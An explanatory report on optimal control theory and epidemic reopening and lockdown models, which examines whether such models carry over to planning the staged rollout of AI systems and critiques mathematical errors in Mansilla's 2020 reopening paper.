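# Optimal control of AI rollout, and where the epidemic-reopening model fails

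## Optimal control, epidemic models and AI incidents

Optimal control is the branch of mathematics that studies how to steer a changing system so that the total result over time is as good as possible. The Russian mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his students formulated its central theorem, the maximum principle, in 1956 and first used it to maximize the speed of a rocket. In 2020 economists and mathematicians, including Mansilla, applied it to reopening economies during the COVID-19 pandemic, to determine how many people to let back to work, and when, if work produces both income and infections.

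A company that opens a new AI system to the public faces a similar choice, because wider access brings more benefit but also more chances for something to go wrong. Nobody appears to have published a version of the reopening model for AI, so judging the analogy means examining its parts, starting with the control theory.

### State, control and objective

A state is a quantity through which the past affects the future, such as the number of infected people, since today's infections cause tomorrow's. The control is the quantity the decision-maker sets at each moment, such as the share of people who may go to work. The objective is the total the decision-maker wants to maximize, usually benefits minus harms over the whole period.

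Economists normally discount that total, giving less weight to what comes later. With a discount rate r, a loss of 1 at time t counts as e^(−rt) today. At 5 percent a year, a loss twenty years off counts for about 37 percent of its size. This matters a good deal when benefits come early and harm comes late.

Take a factory beside a pond. The control u is its output, between 0 and 1, and the state x is the tonnes of waste in the water. Output adds waste, and a fraction δ of the waste breaks down each year:

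dx/dt = u − δx

Output is worth u − u²/2 a year, so each extra bit of production adds less than the one before. Each tonne in the pond does damage c a year. The owner wants to maximise the discounted sum of u − u²/2 − cx over T years, and does not care how much waste is left at the end.

### The maximum principle in four steps

The first step is to form the Hamiltonian, which is the current net benefit plus the value of the changes now under way in the state. Waste is harmful, so its growth counts as a loss. The price on that growth is the shadow cost λ, the future loss that one more tonne causes. (Textbooks work with the costate, which is λ with its sign reversed.) For the factory:

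H = u − u²/2 − cx − λ(u − δx)

The next step is to choose the control that maximizes H at each moment, which here gives u = 1 − λ. An owner who ignored the pond would run at full output, u = 1, while a careful owner reduces output by the shadow cost, λ.

The third step is an equation for how the shadow cost itself moves:

dλ/dt = (r + δ)λ − c

When the horizon is very distant, λ settles at c/(r + δ), the yearly damage from a tonne divided by the sum of the tonne's decay rate and the discount rate.

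The last step is the end condition. Since the final state is free and the objective puts no charge on it, one more tonne at time T costs the owner nothing, so λ(T) = 0. The solution is then

λ(t) = [c/(r + δ)] × [1 − e^(−(r + δ)(T − t))]

Suppose damage is 0.1 per tonne a year, 15 percent of the waste breaks down each year, the discount rate is 5 percent and the horizon is twenty years. The shadow cost starts at about 0.49, so the factory opens at roughly half output. Output reaches 0.68 by year fifteen and 1 in year twenty. It rises because the calculation excludes damage after year twenty, not because the pond has become any safer.

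A planner who dislikes that result can add a terminal cost for what remains at the end, and the final shadow cost then equals the marginal terminal cost. *Beyond just "flattening the curve"* (Kantner and Koprucki, 2020) does this in an epidemic model of Germany, with a terminal cost that penalizes deaths and ending with too many or too few people still susceptible.

The pond problem is also unusually easy to solve. Its state can be calculated forward from a known starting value, and its shadow cost can be calculated independently, backward from a known final value. In an epidemic, the two depend on each other, so researchers have to solve for them together by computer.

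The conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Any optimal path must meet them, but a path can meet them all and still be a bad choice, just as the ground is level at the top of every hill, not only the highest. The factory's problem has a single hill because its benefit curve bends one way and waste responds in proportion to output. An epidemic problem may have several, because new infections depend on several changing quantities multiplied together.

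In *Optimal Control of COVID-19 Infection Rate Considering Social Costs*, Palmer, Zabinsky and Liu (2020) modelled Washington State with the infection rate as the control, and added up the costs of restrictions, hospital care and deaths until the disease was gone. They found two paths that satisfy the maximum principle. "Suppression" imposes strict restrictions immediately and ends the outbreak in 91 days, at $15,137 a person. "Mitigation" restricts contact mainly around the peak. Most of the population catches the disease, and the last case clears after 4,061 days, at $30,226 a person. Only a comparison of the totals shows that suppression costs half as much (the paper's text has "about a third", which its figures do not support).

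The epidemic model's end condition also differs from the factory's, because it requires the disease to be gone. The final shadow cost is then the cost of meeting that requirement. Under suppression, allowing the policy to end with one person still infected would have saved about $2.8 billion.

### Plans and feedback rules

The factory's schedule is an open-loop plan, meaning the owner works out the whole path in advance from a model and then follows it. A feedback rule sets the control based on current measurements, for example by tightening restrictions once infections pass some level. If the model is exact and nothing random happens, an optimal plan and an optimal rule produce the same path. When events depart from the forecast, the paths differ because only the rule adjusts the control to new measurements.

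The main results of Palmer and colleagues are open-loop, meaning the policy is fixed in advance. In an appendix, they let infections and recoveries happen at random and solved for a feedback rule, which gives the right level of restriction for each combination of susceptible and infected people. Because the method must find an answer for every state the epidemic could reach, the computation for all six of their population groups would have grown as the sixth power of the population, so they reduced the model to two groups. The method finds the best policy overall, which was again suppression. They also cite earlier work by Bussell and colleagues in which feedback beat a fixed plan because the simplified model behind the plan lost accuracy over time.

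An optimal plan can also leave very little room for error. The plan Kantner and Koprucki computed for Germany, assuming 30,000 intensive-care beds, keeps the number of critical patients just under the limit for about 300 days. They call it a "tightrope walk" and warn against trying it in reality because their model leaves out random fluctuations.

### The SIR model

Behind all these epidemic papers stands a model that W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick published in 1927. It sorts a population of N people into the susceptible (S), who can still catch the disease, the infected (I), who can pass it on, and the recovered (R), who are immune:

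dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate β reflects how often people meet and how easily the disease passes between them. With a recovery rate of γ, a case lasts 1/γ days on average. Each new infection requires an infected person and a susceptible one, so the rate of new infections, βSI/N, rises with the number of each.

The basic reproduction number R₀ = β/γ is the average number of new cases that one case causes when everybody is susceptible. Later in the outbreak some of the people whom a case meets are already immune, and the number falls to the effective reproduction number, R₀S/N. The second equation then becomes

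dI/dt = γI(R₀S/N − 1)

Infections therefore grow while the effective number is above 1 and shrink once it is below. Kantner and Koprucki put R₀ at 2.7 for Germany in early 2020, so each case causes 2.7 others at the start and 1.35 when half the population is still susceptible. When the susceptible share falls to 1/2.7, or 37 percent, each case just replaces itself, because the virus is as contagious as before but has fewer people to infect. The outbreak continues past this point because the many people infected at the peak still infect others. In Kantner and Koprucki's simulation without restrictions, about 23 million Germans are ill at once and about a million die.

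Restrictions enter the model as a control u that multiplies the transmission rate β, where u is 1 for normal contact and 0 for total isolation. The effective reproduction number is then R₀uS/N. It falls below 1 if a government lowers u enough or if infections sufficiently reduce S, the number of susceptible people. If restrictions alone brought it below 1, most people are still susceptible, and infections rise again when restrictions end unless the disease has gone or a vaccine has arrived.

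The maximum principle gives much the same trade-off here as in the factory example. In the German model, the best level of contact is lower when normal contact would cause more infections right now, and when the shadow cost of one more infection is higher.

### AI incidents and staged rollout

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, has supplied a widely used definition of the harm in question. An AI incident, as Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, give it, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legal rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an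 AI hazard. (The "hazard rate" of statistics is something else: the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet.)

A control model needs a stock, and the natural one is the incident load x, the number of incidents still active and doing harm. A list of incidents records a flow of events, so estimating x from it requires knowing how long incidents last. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* notes that harms differ in whether they can be reversed and whether they are likely to recur, so some incidents may leave the load within a day and others may never leave it.

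The flow by itself doesn't measure danger either. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) splits the number of reported incidents into three factors: how much people use the systems, how often a given amount of use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to notice and report it. It calls the first factor exposure, "the opportunity for harm to occur". The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. If incidents double in a year while use triples, the rate has fallen by a third.

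Self-driving cars have a convenient unit of exposure, the autonomous mile. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) could divide incidents by miles because California requires companies testing such cars to report them. But severe crashes are so rare that showing a difference in safety between systems takes hundreds of millions of miles, according to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026). For a chatbot, one might count users, conversations or completed tasks, and each choice gives a different rate.

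A staged rollout widens access to a system step by step. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a version in which a small, selected group gets access first and a wider public follows. If the system runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can update or withdraw every copy when a problem appears. In control terms, the developer sets the rollout share u, the fraction (between 0 and 1) of possible use that it permits.

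The term has also had a slightly different meaning, in which the stages are successive models. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that findings from the smaller models would inform what it did with the larger ones. The release described in OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) is closer to the rollout share, because a small group of trusted partners had the model first, testing continued, and the company planned to open it to everyone some weeks later.

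### What the transfer assumes

A planner who carried the epidemic model over to an AI rollout would be relying on six assumptions.

1. The planner knows the parameters. Palmer and colleagues could take the length of the infectious period, 4.6 days, from published studies. An AI planner needs the equivalents: how many incidents a unit of use causes, how long they stay active and what they cost.

2. The rules are stationary, which is to say that the equations and their parameters do not change over time. The Washington model holds the disease constant and leaves out mutations. Developers, for their part, keep changing their models.

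3. Harm spreads from case to case. Without the contagion term there is no reproduction number, and incidents that arise from use alone behave like waste in the pond. Statisticians can look for contagion with a Hawkes process, a model of event times in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events.

4. Somebody can measure the state. Even for COVID-19 this took some guesswork: Palmer and colleagues multiplied confirmed cases by 4.6 to estimate the true number, and they concede that perfect information is unrealistic.

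5. The control is reversible. A government can close schools again, and a developer can cut off access to its own servers, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The weights leaked after 12 days, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts.

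6. One decision-maker sets the control. In June 2026 the Trump administration approved the roughly twenty customers who could use GPT-5.6 Sol at first, and Anthropic had just taken two new models offline to comply with a government directive, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Each company also has rivals, whose releases it does not control.

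## Mansilla's reopening model of 2020

R. Mansilla's *How to manage the post pandemic opening?* (2020) presents a reopening model with one control and three states, which a reader can check by hand. The central rule is correct, but the paper contains one sign error and a faulty argument that the resulting path is optimal.

### The model

The control variable *a* is the number of people allowed to work. The state variables are the numbers of people in quarantine (*q*), on ordinary hospital wards (*h*) and in intensive care (*v*). Mansilla uses *u* for intensive care, but this report uses *v* because *u* already stands for the rollout share.

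Patients move in one direction only. New infections enter quarantine at a rate m(q, a), which depends on how many people are already in quarantine and how many are at work. From quarantine they go to the ward, from the ward to intensive care, and then they leave:

dq/dt = m(q, a) − ν_qh q

dh/dt = ν_qh q − ν_hu h

dv/dt = ν_hu h − νv

Each ν is a daily rate. If ν_qh is 0.1, a tenth of the people in quarantine go to hospital each day, and the average time in quarantine is ten days.

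Output follows a Cobb–Douglas function, the economist's usual formula, which multiplies a power of the capital stock by a power of the number of workers. Capital is not one of the states, so a constant B can absorb it, leaving F(a) = Ba^σ with σ between 0 and 1. Each extra worker then adds a little less than the one before. Against output the planner sets three daily costs, β_q for each person in quarantine, β_h for each on the ward and β_u for each in intensive care. (These betas have nothing to do with the transmission rate β of the SIR model.) The total to maximize over T days is

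∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) [F(a) − β_q q − β_h h − β_u v] dt

For the contagion function, Mansilla gives an example:

m(q, a) = ν_qa·q·a + ν_a·a²

The first term grows with contact between workers and people in quarantine. The second grows with contact among workers, some of whom carry the virus without knowing it. Doubling the workforce doubles the first term and quadruples the second, so infections rise faster than employment, while output rises more slowly than employment does.

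### What one more worker costs

For this model the Hamiltonian is

H = e^(−rt) [F(a) − β_q q − β_h h − β_u v] − λ1 [m(q, a) − ν_qh q] − λ2 [ν_qh q − ν_hu h] − λ3 [ν_hu h − νv]

λ1, λ2 and λ3 are the shadow costs of one more person in quarantine, on the ward and in intensive care, respectively. Because H includes the discount factor, these costs are discounted to day zero, whereas the pond's shadow cost was valued at the current day.

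Only two parts of H contain a, namely output and the contagion function. At the best level of a, a small change in it leaves H unchanged, so the derivative is zero:

e^(−rt) F′(a) = λ1 · ∂m/∂a

The left side is the marginal product of work, the output that one more worker adds in a day. The right side is the number of infections that worker causes in a day, times the future cost of each. As long as the left side is larger, the planner should let more people work.

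In the example, ∂m/∂a equals ν_qa q + 2ν_a a. One more worker therefore does more harm when many people are in quarantine, so the planner should then let fewer people work. With the factory by the pond, by contrast, a tonne of waste did the same damage however dirty the water was.

Nobody can look up λ1 in a hospital's records. It comes from a differential equation, and this is where the paper goes wrong.

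### The sign of the shadow cost

Textbooks write the Hamiltonian as H = f + pg, where f is the current benefit, g is the rate of change of the state x, and p is the costate, equal to −λ. The costate then follows dp/dt = −∂H/∂x, the form given in both the University of Oslo's *Essentials of optimal control theory in ECON 4140* (2019) and Hammond's *Lecture Notes 8* (2024).

When the state is harmful, p is negative. In Hammond's example, the planner wants to bring a quantity x down to zero and incurs a penalty of x² at each moment, plus a penalty for moving x. If x starts out positive, p is negative until the final moment.

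Substituting −λ for p reverses the sign of the equation:

dλ/dt = +∂H/∂x

Mansilla puts λ into the Hamiltonian with a minus sign, as a cost, but keeps the minus sign in its equation, which is correct only for a costate. For intensive care this gives dλ3/dt = β_u e^(−rt) − νλ3. The correct equation is

dλ3/dt = νλ3 − β_u e^(−rt)

It still needs an end condition, and the paper never imposes one. Without it, the equation has infinitely many solutions, all of the form β_u e^(−rt)/(r + ν) + Ce^(νt), and C could be any number. The final state is free, as it was for the pond, so λ3(T) = 0 and the solution is

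λ3(t) = β_u e^(−rt) [1 − e^(−(r+ν)(T−t))]/(r + ν)

An intensive-care patient costs β_u a day and stays 1/ν days on average, so λ3 is roughly the daily cost times the average stay when the end of the planning period is far off. Apart from the discount factor in front, this is the pond formula, with the rate at which patients leave intensive care replacing the rate at which waste breaks down.

The wrong sign greatly changes the value of λ3. Lapidus, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Biased and unbiased estimation of the average length of stay* that an average stay of ten days means a daily chance of leaving of 0.10. With that rate, a horizon of 90 days and no discounting, one more patient on the first day adds about ten days of intensive care under the correct equation. Under Mansilla's equation, with the same end condition, λ3 is minus 81,000 days, so an extra critically ill patient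 would count as an enormous benefit.

The shadow costs of quarantine and the ward also turn negative as time approaches T. The rule for a then has no solution, because it equates the marginal product of work, which is positive, with a quantity that is not. A planner using these values would want as many infections as possible, and the model puts no upper limit on a.

The correct formula still requires knowing ν. Lapidus and colleagues followed 59 COVID-19 patients in a Wuhan intensive-care unit. A month after the first admission, the patients who had left had stayed 10.0 days on average, but the average for the whole group was eventually 21.1 days. The early figure was low because short stays end first. A planner using it would have put λ3 at about half its proper level.

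Published figures were also a poor guide. *COVID-19 length of hospital stay* (Rees, Nightingale and colleagues, 2020) combined early studies and found a median intensive-care stay of 7 days outside China. The model needs the mean, which is longer than the median when a few patients stay for weeks. If patients leave at a constant rate, a median of 7 days corresponds to a mean of about 10 days.

The constant rate looks reasonable for the Wuhan patients. With an average stay of 21.1 days, it predicts that 24 percent of them would stay thirty days or more, and 14 of the 59 (24 percent) did.

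### The cost of an infection

The other two equations, with the sign put right, are

dλ2/dt = ν_hu(λ2 − λ3) − β_h e^(−rt)

dλ1/dt = (ν_qh − ∂m/∂q)λ1 − ν_qh λ2 − β_q e^(−rt)

Mansilla's version of the λ1 equation contains another error, with ∂m/∂a printed instead of ∂m/∂q − ν_qh. The derivative with respect to q represents contagion from one case to the next, so omitting it changes what the equation means.

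An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Let a be the share of the normal workforce at work, and let ν_qh = 0.1 and ν_qa = 0.2. Suppose a case spends an average of ten days in quarantine at a cost of 1 per day, five days on the ward at 4 per day, and ten days in intensive care at 10 per day. Each case then costs an average of 10 + 20 + 100 = 130.

With a quarter of the workforce at work, a person in quarantine causes 0.05 infections a day, or 0.5 over ten days. Those infections cause another 0.25, and so on, for a total of two cases including the original. Far from the end of the planning period and without discounting, λ1 is therefore 260. With 40 percent at work, each case causes 0.8 others, so the total is five cases and λ1 rises to 650.

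The ratio ν_qa a/ν_qh is the model's counterpart of the reproduction number, and it reaches 1 when half the workforce is back. From that point on, each case leads to at least one new case on average, and the cost of an infection keeps growing as the planner looks further ahead.

Near T, by contrast, the prescribed workforce grows without limit. The rule requires the marginal product of work to fall to zero along with λ1, but under a Cobb–Douglas function it stays positive however many people work. Capping a at the size of the actual workforce would stop this growth, but the plan would still end with everybody at work. A terminal cost on the people still infected, like the one Kantner and Koprucki put on deaths, would address the cause.

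### Whether the path is optimal

The maximum principle identifies candidates for the optimal control. To prove that a candidate is optimal, economists usually use one of two sufficient conditions, which Oslo and Hammond both set out. Mangasarian's condition requires the Hamiltonian to be jointly concave in the states and the control, meaning that it never curves upward in any direction. Arrow's condition is easier to satisfy. It requires only that the maximized Hamiltonian, which uses the best control for each possible state, be concave in the states.

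Mansilla claims sufficiency after checking the leading minors of the matrix of second derivatives. These are the determinants of the top-left blocks: the first entry, the first two rows and columns, and so on. If their signs strictly alternate, starting with a negative, the function is concave. If some are zero, the check has to cover every principal minor, including those that skip rows and columns.

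The function f(x, y) = y² shows why. Both leading minors of its Hessian are 0, so they don't reveal that the function curves upward in y.

The same thing happens with the paper's contagion function. With the states listed first and the control last, all four leading minors are zero. But the minor formed from q and a alone is

0 × ∂²H/∂a² − (λ1 ν_qa)² = −(λ1 ν_qa)²

Concavity requires this number to be zero or more. It is negative whenever an infection has a cost, so the Hamiltonian is shaped like a saddle, and Mangasarian's condition fails.

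Arrow's sufficiency condition also fails, because it requires the maximized Hamiltonian to be concave in q. For any fixed workforce, H is a straight line in q. The maximized Hamiltonian takes the highest of these lines at each q, so it is a convex curve.

Concavity fails because low infection and high employment reinforce each other. When few people are infected, an extra worker does little harm, so more people can work, which raises the value of keeping infections low. As a result, more than one path may satisfy the maximum principle, as suppression and mitigation both did in the Washington model. A large enough q² term in the contagion function would restore concavity, but it would mean that people in quarantine create new cases by meeting each other, even though they are already infected.

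Mansilla's path could still be optimal, because both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The Oslo notes give an example in which a planner uses up a fixed stock and earns the square of the rate of use, discounted over time. The Hamiltonian curves upward in the control, so Mangasarian's condition fails. But the best plan is to use the stock at the maximum rate until it is gone, and Arrow's condition confirms this.

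Mansilla's example has no such fallback. Calvia, Gozzi and colleagues (2022) explain in *A simple planning problem for COVID-19 lockdown* that the product of two changing quantities causes the same problem in SIR-based lockdown models. The remaining options are to find the candidates by computer and compare their totals, or to use a method that searches over every state. Mansilla's paper has no numerical solution, so there are no totals to compare.

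### The warning sign of a rebound

Mansilla also proposes a warning sign of a rebound. In this model the earliest evidence has to come from quarantine, because the ward and intensive care fill up only afterwards. The number in quarantine rises whenever new infections exceed departures:

m(q, a) > ν_qh q

However, a rise in the number of people in quarantine may level off or may continue. This example keeps the earlier invented numbers and assumes that workers would infect each other at a rate of 800 a day if everybody were at work. With a quarter of the workforce active, the number in quarantine settles at 1,000. If the government then lets 40 percent work, the number grows by 108 a day at first and levels off at 6,400. If it lets 60 percent work, the number grows by 308 a day at first and never levels off.

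Both reopenings set off a simple alarm on the first day. After thirty days, the daily increase has fallen to 59 in the milder reopening and risen to 561 in the other. A useful warning therefore depends on whether the daily increase is growing, or on an estimate of whether each case leads to more than one new case on average.

Real case data make that hard to see. Infections show up in the records days after they happen, which *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* describes as one of the main difficulties. The latest days are also the least complete, since some infected people have no symptoms yet and others are waiting for a test result, as *A decoupled ensemble framework for real-time nowcasting of COVID-19 case numbers* explains. These missing cases make an accelerating outbreak look as if it were levelling off.

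Some epidemiologists hoped to detect an approaching wave without estimating transmission. As the reproduction number rises towards 1, small outbreaks take longer to die out, so case counts should become more variable and more like the counts just before them. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* (Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2022) tested ten indicators of these changes on data from 27 European countries. Most tended to fall before the second wave. In Germany, one rose significantly and six fell.

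Their explanation is that the second wave came too soon after the first. In a simulation where restrictions held the reproduction number at 0.5 for 200 days before it slowly rose, the indicators worked as expected. When restrictions lasted only 50 days, the first wave was still declining, and the variability of the counts declined with it. Dablander and colleagues tested statistical trends, so their result does not challenge the threshold of 1. But it suggests that a government reopening soon after a first wave, as in the situation Mansilla had in mind, could not have relied on such trends for warning that the threshold was near.

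### What the model leaves out

The most consequential omission is the pool of susceptible people, which shrinks in the SIR model and in the equations of Calvia and colleagues. Mansilla's contagion function doesn't account for having fewer people left to infect. In the example with 60 percent at work, the model puts nearly 23 million people in quarantine after a year, even for a country of five million.

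For a short plan in which few people catch the disease, this introduces little error, because the susceptible share hardly changes. Over a longer period, it rules out any path on which immunity builds up, such as the "mitigation" path that Palmer and colleagues found. Immunity would also reduce the net harm of an infection, since a person who has recovered can't catch the disease again.

In the model, nobody recovers in quarantine. Everyone there moves to a hospital ward and then to intensive care, which is why a case costs 130 in the invented example. If only one in twenty people leaving quarantine needed hospital and the rest went home, a case would cost 16. A planner who used the model unadjusted would overstate the cost of infection about eightfold and keep far too many people from working.

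Deaths, by contrast, reduce the total cost, because the objective assigns no cost to death itself. The daily cost of intensive care stops when a patient dies, just as it does when one recovers. If a new treatment kept dying patients alive longer without saving them, the model would count only the extra expense.

The paper's abstract stresses the unusually long incubation period of COVID-19, but none of the model's three states includes people who are infected and don't yet know it. New infections enter quarantine at once. This makes the control seem to work faster than it really does, since a government that reopens too far will keep seeing the results of its earlier, more cautious policy for several days.

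Finally, the model assumes that the planner knows m exactly and that m never changes. More handwashing, a new variant or better office ventilation would all change it. Near the threshold, even a small error greatly changes the cost of an infection. With 40 percent of the workforce active, that cost was 650, but if ν_qa is really 0.22 instead of 0.2, it is 1,083. A 10 percent increase in the contagion rate thus raises the cost the planner weighs against work by 67 percent.

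## Lockdown plans and the cost of wrong parameters

Mansilla gives no numerical solution, so a planner can't learn from the reopening model how much worse a plan would do if its parameters were wrong. Other teams solved their models numerically, and some then tested a finished plan on a disease with different parameters. A government is in roughly that position when its early estimates turn out to be wrong.

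### A lockdown plan from April 2020

Alvarez, Argente and Lippi (2020), in *A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lockdown*, looked for the lockdown that best balances deaths against lost output. (Calvia and colleagues later studied the mathematics of the same problem under almost the same title.) The lockdown enters the SIR model like this:

dS/dt = −βSI(1 − θL)²

dI/dt = βSI(1 − θL)² − γI

S and I are now shares of the population. L is the share of susceptible and infected people in lockdown, and θ is the lockdown's effectiveness, which is below 1 because people still have some contact. The square appears because the lockdown keeps some of both groups at home. If it halves each group's contacts, new infections fall to a quarter.

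People who have recovered go back to work, since the baseline assumes a test that can identify them. The planner chooses L over time to minimize

∫₀^∞ e^(−(r+ρ)t) [wL(S + I) + Dφ(I)I] dt

The first term in the brackets is the lost output of people in lockdown, w per person. The second is the cost of deaths, where φ(I) is the rate at which infected people die and D is the cost of one death. A vaccine and a cure arrive together at a rate ρ and end the problem. With an average wait of eighteen months and a discount rate of 5 percent, a loss one year away counts for about 49 percent of its size, mainly because the vaccine may arrive before then.

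Minimizing the cost at each moment gives a rule much like Mansilla's:

w(S + I) = 2θ(1 − θL)βSI × λ

The left side is the output lost by widening the lockdown slightly. The right side is the number of infections this prevents, times the shadow cost λ of moving one person from susceptible to infected. When very few people are infected, the left side is larger even with no lockdown, so the planner waits.

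In the baseline, a case lasts 18 days and causes 0.2 new ones a day at first, which puts R₀ at 3.6. The share of infected people who die rises from 1 percent when few are ill to 3 percent when 40 percent of the population is ill at once. A death costs 20 years of GDP per head, or about $1.3 million. The lockdown can cover at most 70 percent of people, because some have to supply food and health care.

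If 1 percent of the population is infected at the start, the best lockdown begins two weeks later, covers 60 percent of people after a month, and shrinks to 20 percent after three months. It costs 8 percent of a year's GDP. Under this plan, deaths and lost output together are as bad as permanently losing 1.5 percent of output, compared with 1.9 percent without a lockdown, so even the best plan avoids only about a fifth of the damage.

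In the published version, *A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lock-down, Testing, and Tracing* (Alvarez, Argente and Lippi, 2021), the lockdown covers almost 50 percent of people after a month and ends in just under four months. The lockdown in the draft lasted about as long but kept about ten percentage points more people at home.

The draft's plan saves so little partly because its lockdown is weak. With θ at 0.5, the strictest lockdown allowed multiplies transmission by (1 − 0.35)², or 0.42, which lowers the reproduction number from 3.6 to 1.5. Infections therefore keep growing until about a third of the population is no longer susceptible. The planner can slow the epidemic but cannot stop it early, which rules out "suppression" in the sense of Palmer and colleagues. With θ at 0.7, the same lockdown would lower the reproduction number to 0.94, and suppression would be possible. Alvarez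 and colleagues call 0.5 reasonable but admit they have no hard evidence for it.

### What the plan depends on

The value of a life has a large effect. Alvarez and colleagues use a figure far below the usual American one, which is around 150 years of GDP per head, on the grounds that most people who die of COVID-19 had fewer years left than average. Their draft reports these alternatives:

| Cost of a death, in years of GDP per head | Length of lockdown | Output lost, as a share of one year's GDP |
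|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 50 days | 4% |
| 20 (baseline) | about 4 months | 8% |
| 30 | just over 6 months | 12% |
| 80 | at its maximum for about 8 months | 32% |

Even more depends on whether the disease becomes deadlier when many people have it at once. If the fatality rate stays at 1 percent however full the hospitals are, the best policy is no lockdown. In this model a lockdown mostly spreads infections out over time, which in that case saves too few lives to justify its cost. The pandemic still costs 0.9 percent of output forever.

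Testing has a smaller effect on welfare. Without a test for immunity, the lockdown must include people who have recovered, which reduces output without preventing infections. As more people recover, the lockdown becomes less worthwhile, so it ends sooner and more abruptly. The total output lost is about the same, because the shorter lockdown covers more people. Alvarez and colleagues put the value of the test at about 2 percent of a year's GDP in both the draft and the published paper. In the published paper, they also consider testing, tracing and quarantining contacts, and find that this works best alongside a lockdown.

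In the draft, halving the transmission rate also shortens the lockdown to about two and a half months and makes it start much later. In April 2020 a planner had little basis for choosing between these cases, yet the choice moves the lockdown's dates by weeks or months.

### Why there can be several best plans

In a convex problem, a compromise between two plans is never worse than the two are on average, but in an epidemic it can be worse than either. For example, a plan halfway between suppression and mitigation, the two plans that Palmer and colleagues found, could keep people from work for months and still let most of them catch the disease.

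The model contains the product SI(1 − θL)², the same kind of multiplication that made Mansilla's proof of optimality fail. Because of this product, a method that improves a plan by small steps can get stuck at one that is better than all similar plans but worse than a very different one. Alvarez and colleagues therefore calculated the lowest achievable cost for every combination of S and I on a large grid. Their results also give the best lockdown for any state of the epidemic, including when the government has started late.

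Caulkins, Grass and colleagues (2021) show in *The optimal lockdown intensity for COVID-19* how much competing plans can differ. Their model has five states: the susceptible, the infected, the recovered, the level of employment, and lockdown fatigue, which builds up under restrictions and makes people less careful. The model also assumes that intensive care beds are limited, and that of the patients who need one, 45 percent die if they get it and all die if they don't.

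The optimal strategy takes one of three forms, depending on the cost of a death. When that cost is low, the planner imposes one short lockdown to lower the peak of infections. When it is intermediate, the planner imposes two lockdowns, one early and one shortly before the vaccine arrives. When it is high, the planner imposes a single lockdown that lasts until the vaccine arrives.

As the value placed on a life rises, the optimal plan changes gradually from one lockdown to two, then jumps to a sustained lockdown when a life is valued at 17,888 days of output per head, or about 49 years. At that value the double and sustained lockdowns are equally good, so a slight change in either direction determines which is better. Under the sustained lockdown, unemployment stays around 40 percent for more than a year and infections remain low. Under the double lockdown, most people keep their jobs through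 most of the epidemic, but the early wave overwhelms the hospitals.

Economists call such a tie a Skiba point, and for some parameters Caulkins and colleagues found three different strategies tied. They conclude that two people can agree about the disease and the economics and still want opposite policies. They also say that no sufficiency condition holds for their model, so "optimal" means the best plan they found in a systematic search.

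When two lockdown plans score nearly the same by the planner's own measure, a planner who is slightly wrong about the value of a life loses very little by that measure, although the choice of plan makes a great difference to who suffers. Mistakes about the disease can lead to larger losses.

### Fixed, open-loop and feedback policies

Cornfeld, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating macroeconomic and public health impacts in social planning policies*, compared three kinds of policy in one model. A fixed policy cuts employment by the same amount until a vaccine arrives, which they expect after about eighteen months. An open-loop policy varies the cut over time, following a schedule they computed with an algorithm based on the maximum principle. A feedback policy adjusts employment to keep the effective reproduction number near a target.

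The model also lets people protect themselves without orders. They learn to avoid crowds and wear masks within about a month, and they work less when deaths rise. Employment falls by the larger of the government's cut and the voluntary one. The optimal plan minimizes the combined loss from deaths and from the welfare people give up by working and consuming less.

If the planner knows the parameters, the open-loop policy beats the fixed one. It restricts work lightly at first, tightens the restrictions as infections grow, and relaxes them when the vaccine is near. A version with only three levels of restriction does almost as well as one that changes continuously, so the schedule is simple enough to use in practice.

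Cornfeld and colleagues solved for the best schedule at an R₀ of about 2.56, 2.86 and 3.16. During the strict phase, the cuts in employment differed by about 400 percent between the mildest case and the worst, while the target reproduction number differed by only about 6 percent and was always slightly below 1.

Their parameters suggest why. Once people have learned to protect themselves, the reproduction number with everybody at work is about 1.2 in the mildest case and 1.8 in the worst. To bring it down to 1, the government has to cut it by 0.2 in the mildest case and 0.8 in the worst. A modest error about the disease therefore becomes a fourfold error in the cut that the lockdown must achieve.

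They then applied the schedule for one disease to another. If the disease spread less easily than the planner believed, the schedule wasted a lot of output and saved few extra lives. If the disease spread more easily, many more people died and the economy gained little. Errors about how strongly employment affects transmission had similar results. The feedback policy did nearly as well as the optimum when the parameters were right, and much better than the schedule when they were wrong.

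The optimal plan is still useful, because Cornfeld and colleagues took the target for their feedback rule from it. The rule is a PID controller, a standard device in engineering. It responds to how far the reproduction number is from the target, how long the gap has lasted and how quickly it is changing. A second controller stops the government from changing its policy more than about once every two weeks.

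But the comparison favors feedback in one respect, because the simulated controller receives the true reproduction number without error or delay and recalculates every 14 minutes. Real estimates depend on cases that are recorded days late. The study shows that feedback can make up for not knowing R₀, but it gives much less reason to think that feedback can make up for not knowing the current state of the epidemic.

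Another way to use feedback is to keep the model but solve it again as data come in, carrying out only the first part of each plan. *Robust and optimal predictive control of the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020) compares this with a single plan made at the start. The single plan led to many more deaths when the disease spread faster than the model assumed, and imposed more distancing than necessary when it spread more slowly.

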